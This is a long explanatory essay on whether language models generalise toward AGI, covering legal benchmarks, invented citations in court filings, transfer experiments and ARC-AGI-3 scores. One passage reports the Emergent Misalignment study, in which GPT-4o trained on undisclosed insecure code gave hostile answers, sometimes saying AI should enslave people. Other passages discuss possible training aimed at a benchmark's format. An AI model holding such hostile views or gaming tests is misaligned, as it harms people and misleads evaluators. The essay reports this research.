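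The revised test also measures how consistent the models are. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Sometimes the same model searched the project's messages in one run and ignored them in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 looked at the messages in only about 15% of runs, even though their instructions said the messages might contain useful information. Both did considerably better when they looked. A lawyer would make the same mistake by never asking the café owner how she contacted the builder.

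Scores on another test are far lower. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, worked with Mercor on 1,749 tasks in 24 areas of practice. The tasks require finished documents, such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score in Mercor's late-2026 ranking, at 27.4%. In an earlier ranking, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, Opus 4.8 scored 9.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 4.1%.

Part of the spread in scores between tests comes from how many points an answer must get right. Suppose a model gets each required point right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will fully complete 59% of tasks with five required points, but only 39% of tasks with nine. The law tasks in APEX-Agents have between four and five points on average, and Legal Research Bench has more than nine, so work of the same quality could get quite different headline scores on the two.

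### Clients, opponents and judges

The café owner's lawyer also has to draw out the facts and bargain with the insurer. These skills are harder to test, because a good question or a good compromise has no answer key. Scale AI's professional reasoning benchmark, PRBench, takes its 500 law items from legal practice, according to *PLawBench* (2026). However, Drozdov and colleagues class it as a single-exchange test, in which a model can't ask follow-up questions.

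The most direct comparison of exams with advice comes from China. *LexRubric* (2026) tested models on questions in the style of the judicial exam and on legal consultations, and most strong models did better on the exam questions. The consultations were longer and messier, and the model had to work out what the person wanted, put the facts in order and suggest what to do. This supports the weak form of the claim about evidence. Exam marks overstate how well these models advise people, but models with good marks can often give useful advice.

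*LegalWorld* (2026) simulates a case from the first consultation to the trial. All the models it tested did worse at courtroom advocacy than at drafting documents. Negotiation scores are also modest. The best model in Mercor's ranking, Grok 4.7, scored 49.5% on RedlineBench, which consists of 140 tasks from three contract negotiations in which the parties take turns responding. Exchanging edits to a software contract is only a small part of settling a dispute, and probably the easiest part to test.

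The table lists the highest scores from these tests. Mercor sells training data and evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in tests that developers want to do well on.

| Test | Work | Tested by | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Research questions, no tools | Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% |
| Legal Research Bench | Research questions, with search | Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% |
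| APEX-Agents, original law tasks | Answers from a project's files | Mercor | GPT-6 Astra | 67.9% |
| Harvey LAB | Memos and marked-up contracts | Mercor | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.4% |
| RedlineBench | Contract negotiation | Mercor | Grok 4.7 | 49.5% |

Vals AI tested models released between February and June 2026, so its results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

### People who use the tools

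A lawyer can use a model that would be unsafe on its own if she catches its mistakes. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials, though with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial, in which some of the students had GPT-4 and everyone's work was graded blind. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

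Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer systems in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent, a legal research product that retrieves real legal sources before it answers. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from the law schools of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as writing an email to a client, a contract or an analysis of a complaint. They did two tasks with each system and two without AI, assigned at random.

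LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent both substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks and raised productivity on five, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The students' analysis went deeper with o1-preview, and Vincent did not lead to more hallucinations. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent, provided free access to their products.

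These are large effects for systems from 2024. But the trial had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the students contributed. They might have greatly improved weak drafts or passed on good ones with few changes.

Another trial tested whether the tools stop students from learning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 students a packet of five sources on an obscure area of property law. One group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo explaining the rule, and the other could not. Everyone then took a short closed-book quiz and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, both without AI. Finally, all students had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

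The group with early access to Gemini wrote better first memos and finished them faster. Its understanding of the law did not suffer, contrary to what the researchers had predicted, and it also did better on the second memo. Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). A simpler possible explanation is that the Gemini group had better notes, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second.

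The final revision often made the memos slightly worse. Gemini tended to improve weak work but could damage strong work, so the results may not apply to experienced lawyers. A rewrite may do more harm to a specialist's work than to a second-year student's, though the specialist is also more likely to notice the mistakes.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have failed most visibly at checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline, lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

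The case was the first to become widely known. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, records court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, usually invented citations. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Vaquill attributed 885 of the American cases to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts or regulators imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases.

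Language models also misdescribe real cases and produce false quotations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who only checks that a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors.

Judges and prosecutors have also cited cases that do not exist. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a non-existent decision and quoted people who did not exist. A clerk had drafted the order with AI, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In England a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian article quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’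 in court?* (2026).

The database can't show how often AI produces such errors, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases go unnoticed. More use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges could each raise the count, even if the tools were becoming more accurate. Measuring error rates requires testing the tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the best-known test, in which Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools. These tools retrieved real legal documents before answering, which was supposed to prevent hallucinations.

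Later measurements are more encouraging but not directly comparable. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs contained every required point but failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the answer named. That figure excludes bad citations in answers that were wrong for other reasons. Courts have seen errors from specialist products as well as chatbots. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, the lawyer admitted to using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw.

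American court rules make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tools were used to prepare it. This responsibility is part of a lawyer's work, and a model could not acquire it through more training. Even a model that never invented a case would have no licence to lose, so somebody else would have to answer for its advice unless the law changed.

### Could a model advise the café owner?

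In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would soon automate most legal work and would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months. The prediction about performance looks more plausible now than it did then, at least for tasks that start with a complete file and have one right answer. Automating most legal work would require much more, because a firm can't remove the lawyer from a job if it still needs her to interview the client, check the work and sign it.

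Smith's reply to Suleyman in Mind Matters uses an example much like the café owner's. A prosecutor has offered a defendant a deal, and the defence lawyer must weigh the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's competence and how the defendant might do as a witness. Smith argues that a language model can't understand this information or turn it into subjective probabilities. He also argues that no amount of further training will change that, which applies the claim about the path to a single profession.

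Smith is right that the exam-like part of the work ends here. But a model will give a probability if asked, and researchers could test how accurate its estimates are. They could give models and experienced lawyers the same files from several hundred pending cases, ask each for the chance of winning, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Clients should win about 60% of the cases that a good forecaster rates at 60%. Smith offers no such comparison. The benchmarks do not show that models forecast well either, because Drozdov and colleagues deliberately left out strategy, judgement under uncertainty, client counselling and negotiation.

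A reader of Smith's article asked GPT-5.2 to analyse it. *Of Logic and Lawyers*, a Mind Matters article by the computer scientist George Montañez, reproduces the answer. According to the answer, full automation within 18 months was indeed implausible, but people don't produce coherent probabilities either, and a model trained on thousands of plea negotiations and jury verdicts might approximate them well. Smith called the answer impressive. Montañez was less impressed, because a model can summarise an argument without understanding it. He adds that a trial lawyer must watch the jury's faces and adjust as she goes. He accepts that AI may eventually manage this, but doubts that it will within 18 months.

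Luis Villa, a lawyer with more than 15 years' experience, thinks much of this debate relies on the wrong tests. In his blog post *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers*, he compares an uninstructed chatbot to a bright undergraduate who has picked up legal terms from television. Asking it to infer what a specialist would do reveals little about how useful it could be in a law firm. He argues that the model will often do a task very well if a lawyer writes out in detail what it involves. He adds that programmers who praise language models are usually praising elaborate harnesses, on which companies have spent far more than anyone has on legal ones.

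The results from Legal Research Bench partly support Villa, since the same model did about five times better with tools. But even the best combination of model and tools in mid-2026 failed on more than half the questions. Those tools supplied search rather than the detailed instructions he recommends, so a well-built legal product might do better.

His approach suits work that comes up often. A firm that handles hundreds of building disputes could give a model a checklist: look for a notice clause, ask how the client reported the defect, and request any texts or photographs. The firm could also add its record of what similar claims had settled for. With that help, a model might advise the café owner competently. Villa concedes that for a dispute a lawyer sees once in her career, writing the instructions would take longer than doing the work. The person who writes the checklist has also already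 decided which facts matter, and knowing that is much of what the café owner was paying a lawyer for.

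## Does skill learned on one kind of task carry over to others?

A checklist for building disputes might help a model with the next case about a leaking roof, but it won't help with a client's divorce unless the model can apply what it learned to a different kind of case. The dog analogy assumes that drilled skills never carry over like this. Psychologists have studied how far training carries over in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on models.

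### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying what is learned on one task to another. It is near if the tasks are similar and far if they are not. A lawyer who has written many leases relies on near transfer when she writes her first crane rental contract. If writing leases also made her better at chess, that would be far transfer.

People are not very good at far transfer. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. Their estimates improved, but much of the improvement disappeared when they judged other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. More than a century later, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess lessons make children better at mathematics and reasoning. On average the lessons seemed to help, but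 the benefit nearly vanished in studies that gave the comparison group another new activity.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in 2002 that the debate had lasted so long partly because researchers drew the line between near and far transfer in different places. They proposed recording separately how much two tasks differ in subject, setting, timing, purpose and other respects. A client interview, for example, is similar to a bar exam in subject but very different in setting and purpose.

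Given these results, the dog analogy counts against language models only if they fail on tasks close to the ones they practised, where people usually succeed. Law school doesn't make anyone good at chess or plumbing, and a lawyer's wider abilities come mostly from the rest of her life. A model whose legal skill didn't carry over to distant subjects would be no worse than a lawyer in that respect.

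### A model that fails on the easiest puzzle

The science writer Aatish Bhatia built a model that fails in this way. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a line of text using 17 different symbols, one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop to mark the end. The first 16 symbols show the starting board, and the symbols between them and the full stop show which tile moves at each step. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained a small network of the type behind ChatGPT to predict the next symbol. The network had no other training.

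It solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it made exactly the same moves as the conventional program. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards and the million it trained on are only 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

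The cause was the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through nearly solved boards, so the model had practised the last move a million times, but only after a long run of other moves. A person who can finish the puzzle after eighty moves can also finish it when it starts nearly solved, because the tiles look the same. The model had apparently learned something that depended on how the puzzle began.

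Legal text may have a similar bias. Judges write opinions about disputes that were hard enough to reach court, and examiners set problems in which something has gone wrong. A model trained only on these might do badly with a client who has no case or no legal problem. Commercial models also train on many everyday questions, so their gaps are probably smaller and harder to predict.

Full-size language models have failed at a smaller version of the same game for a different reason. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four of them the 8-puzzle, which has a three-by-three board, and did not let them write code. Even when a separate program supplied the valid moves at each turn, none solved a puzzle. They had almost certainly trained on descriptions of the game and on programs that solve it, but this knowledge did not carry over to playing.

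### Good predictions without the underlying rule

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions well before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law:

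$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data.

If the network had learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces too. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but it did so badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19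 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model that received the masses, speeds and relative positions directly produced Newton's law every time.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why skill at one task may not carry over to another. Networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning the distinctions that affect the next token, so it may never learn the others. *Potemkin Understanding* found a comparable gap in commercial models, which could define concepts that they then misapplied.

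The orbit result turned out to depend on details of the design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated token. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not work out the force of gravity, which depends on them.

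Liu and colleagues gave the network plain numbers instead of tokens, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but with only the last few positions it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

A general-purpose network can therefore infer forces from orbits, although the original design failed to do so after training on 20 billion tokens. None of the three changes contains information about gravity, but the people who chose them already knew the answer. This result supports critics who doubt that more data alone produces understanding, but it weakens any claim that networks of this type can't acquire it.

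### One step outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between nearly identical tasks. They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAWS becomes YNJF. The other moves the first letter to the end, so LAWS becomes AWSL. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models wrote out the intermediate step as well as the answer.

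The models were right 100% of the time on combinations from their training. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on every combination except the second operation applied twice, which turns LAWS into AWSL and then WSLA. These models were right 0.01% of the time on the omitted combination, describing the right steps but giving the wrong answers. In another test, models that had practised the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. They wrote the wrong steps but got the right answers, because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result.

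Very little extra training repaired the failure. When about 15 in every 100,000 further examples showed the missing combination, the models quickly learned it.

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the average loss on new data, and the first term on the right is the loss on the training examples. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the two kinds of data differ, from 0 to 1. The last term shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows, and δ is the small chance that the inequality fails. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, so the formula no longer excludes any result, and a model may do well on unfamiliar tasks or fail completely.

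A more basic limit of the experiment is that training on only two operations does little to teach a model what "do it twice" means in general, whereas a commercial model has trained on text about thousands of procedures. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks. But they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure how unfamiliar a test is to a commercial model.

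Early GPT models showed a milder version of this weakness. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an experiment by Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis. Shown that "abcd" changes to "abce", both people and models usually change "ijkl" to "ijkm". When Mitchell and Lewis put the alphabet in a different order, people still did well, but the models usually failed.

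### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known argument that reasoning models don't generalise is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave the models puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small stacks but almost always failed beyond a certain size. They wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and giving them a method helped little. Tangermann called the paper "damning" in *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children's Game*.

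Some of the collapse in scores follows from the length of the puzzles. A tower of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, however many discs there are, and its errors are independent. It will finish five discs (31 moves) on 86% of attempts, eight discs (255 moves) on 28% and ten discs (1,023 moves) on 0.6%.

Alex Lawsen raised further objections in a reply he wrote with the chatbot Claude. A full list of moves for the largest towers exceeded the models' output limit. Another set of puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, included some that had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for a large tower, the models could write it.

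Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's results in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but he conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so human failures don't excuse a model's. This is a reasonable demand to make of AGI, but in making it Marcus gives up the claim that these failures separate models from people who can reason.

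A comparison in Apple's paper is better evidence of weak transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11, so length can't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains many worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi but few of river crossings that size.

### Training that does spread

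Mathematics has become the favourite subject for training reasoning models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared over 20 open models to test whether this training helps with other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally improved in other areas too, but those trained on worked solutions often got worse outside mathematics.

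The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters and trained two copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning on checked answers. The table gives the average scores on four tests of each kind:

| Tests | Before training | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
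|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but their four separate scores average 51.0%.)

Much of the gain in the middle row comes from one test of planning, where both copies rose from 10.7% to over 65%. Across the other three tests, the copy trained on worked solutions gained less than one point, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained almost ten. Some of these gains may come from better habits of answering, since the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. But both copies began from that same model, so the difference between them still needs an explanation.

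The benefits of reinforcement learning, the method closer to dog training, spread to other tasks, but those of imitation did not. Huan and colleagues attribute this difference to how much each method changes the model. Imitation pulls the model towards another model's wording, including words that have nothing to do with the task. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and it mostly made connecting words such as "But" and "So" more likely.

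Training on one kind of task can also have unwanted effects on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them programming tasks, in which it supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. Afterwards, about a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions were hostile or dangerous. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

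Betley and colleagues then trained another copy on the same insecure code, but this time the requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy gave normal answers to the unrelated questions. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from whether it was helpful or harmful in context. The dog analogy doesn't allow for the context of a trained task to affect behavior on unrelated tasks in this way.

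### Puzzles that nobody has practised

François Chollet designed a test in 2019 to go with his argument that enough training data can produce skill without general reasoning. A task in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In one public task, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, and the second has the same outlines with the enclosed areas filled in yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule and needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge of law or history doesn't help.

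GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version of the tests in 2024. That December, an early version of o3 reached 87.5% using an enormous amount of computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a second version in March 2025, with rules that interact or depend on context. The public version of o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games. A player has a few controls and must find out what they do, what counts as winning and how to win, without any instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

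$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model could total 50% by solving every game with about 1.4 times as many actions as the human, so that score doesn't necessarily mean it solved half the games. By the same formula, most of the ten human players would score below 100%.

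At launch, the best published score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize later revised its figures and put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores have risen steeply since then:

| Model | Date | ARC Prize's standard harness | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
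| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Alberto Romero notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both earlier versions but 7.8% on this one. Its skill at static puzzles seemed to have carried over only weakly to games, though OpenAI suspected that the harness was responsible for the low score.

### How much of the score comes from the harness?

When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, its harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept its earlier reasoning, and the software summarised the older part of the record when it grew too long instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI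 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, almost a fivefold rise. OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so it probably measured from a different baseline.

Chollet accepted the objection in part. He rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings that every customer can use. Tests with Duke University had already shown the reason for this rule. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness handmade for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the skill came largely from the people who wrote the harness.

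The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ for the same reason as OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long records. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up.

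More effort made hardly any difference once the model kept its reasoning, so most of its losses under the standard harness probably came from losing track of the game. It would be odd to test a person by erasing her memory after every move and leaving her a notepad, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of what the product can do. The 62.7% is better for comparison with earlier models, and it is still more than a hundred times the best score in March.

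ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which it could hardly have done by trial and error. Astra found a short rule and used it to act in a new situation, which is close to what the orbit model failed to do.

### Could developers have trained for the test?

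ARC Prize doesn't publish the games on which it scores the leading models, but it has published 25 others, and anyone can build similar ones. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the rise, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how training on similar games might work. Annotators could label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries, and reinforcement learning could then reward exploration and the discovery of rules.

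Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, offers a partial check on whether skill carries over. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game.

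Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader but much smaller gains on Witness.

The published evidence suggests that targeted training explains part of the rise, at least for Opus 5, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. If it explains most of the rise, the models have shown near transfer, from practice games to new games of the same kind. Neither the dog in the analogy nor Zhao and colleagues' small models could manage that, but it would be much weaker evidence of a general ability to learn.

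The history of the series fits both explanations. Scores have fallen from high levels to almost nothing with each new format, which suggests that earlier gains were partly specific to the old format. But models have taken much less time to reach high scores on each new version, from about five years on the first to less than a year and a half on the second and about six months on the third. This may be because models have become more general, or because developers have become quicker at preparing them for a new test.

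### Robots and a strange keyboard

Anthropic made a stronger claim about transfer in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

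In an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that its model is better at controlling robots, even on tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". If the model learned this only from text, code and pictures, it would be a striking case of far transfer. But the wording leaves open the possibility that the model trained on other robot tasks, in which case the transfer would be nearer.

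Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, gave the same model a smaller task. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. The device was unfamiliar, but programming is among the skills that developers train most. Mollick still finds the model's abilities uneven, but he says the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer appear as simple errors.

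### Two programming students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a comparison similar to the dog analogy. One student, who wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, working through every kind of problem and memorising every technique. Another practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme, and that they generalise dramatically worse than people.

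His comparison is fairer than the one with the dog, because the first student can program. Someone who does very well after 100 hours of practice probably has an ability that will help with other tasks, while 10,000 hours of practice could produce the same result without that ability. DeepSeek's model made millions of attempts at practice problems before it did well on the AIME, whereas a school student with the same score may have worked through a few thousand.

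The comparison is less useful for judging what the first student could become. If that student had also spent 10,000 hours on contracts, another 10,000 on negotiation and so on through every profession, they would seldom need far transfer. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, describes a similar approach to training models in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. When a leading company wants its model to do well in some niche of finance or healthcare, researchers may laboriously collect and clean data for that niche. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng writes that people generalise to a far wider range of tasks after much less practice.

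Ng doesn't expect piecemeal training to produce AGI within a few years, but he does expect rapid progress from combining it with the limited transfer that models already show. On that view, weak transfer makes reaching AGI slow and expensive but not impossible. Piecemeal training works best where developers know in advance what the model should practise and can tell whether it did well. It helps least with problems that nobody has met before, which people often bring to lawyers.

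## What is the case that language models lead to general intelligence?

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is much more optimistic than Andrew Ng about large language models. In an April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Alex Kantrowitz asked him why the company was abandoning video generation to concentrate on its GPT models. Brockman replied that people had long debated how far text models could go and that "we have definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI".

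He admitted that this was a bet and that OpenAI might miss something by making it. R&D World reports that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and that he expected it within a couple of years. The AGI he has in mind would still be uneven but could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

### From predicting text to general ability

The reasoning behind such optimism starts with pretraining. Suppose a judgment reads: "The contract required written notice within 30 days. The owner first wrote on day 41. Her claim therefore". The next word is probably "fails", but if she had written on day 14, it would probably be "succeeds". There are far too many combinations of deadlines and dates to memorise, so a model that predicts the word reliably must somehow compare the two numbers. Supporters argue from cases like this that predicting text well requires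 a model of what the text is about. Brockman similarly told Kantrowitz that deep learning learns the rules that generated the data and can apply them in new contexts.

Supporters also point to the scaling law, which describes how prediction improves steadily as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Exam results have generally improved along with prediction. Reinforcement learning and tools let a model do jobs with many steps, not just give single answers. Brockman argues that pretraining and reinforcement learning help each other, because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it learns from its own attempts.

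Finally, supporters point out that later models have done many of the things critics said language models couldn't do, such as writing law school essays and winning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. They expect future models to close the remaining gaps.

But good prediction doesn't always require the right model of the subject. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law, and a similar network came close to learning it only after other researchers changed the design.

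The record of closing gaps is also less impressive than it looks, because of how researchers choose what to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the most cited measurements of progress. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind those measurements writes that he and his colleagues, like most benchmark designers, mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If researchers pick tests this way, nearly every gap they measure will close, whatever happens to the gaps they don't measure. One gap that had not closed by GPT-5 was storing new memories.

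### How long a task can a model complete?

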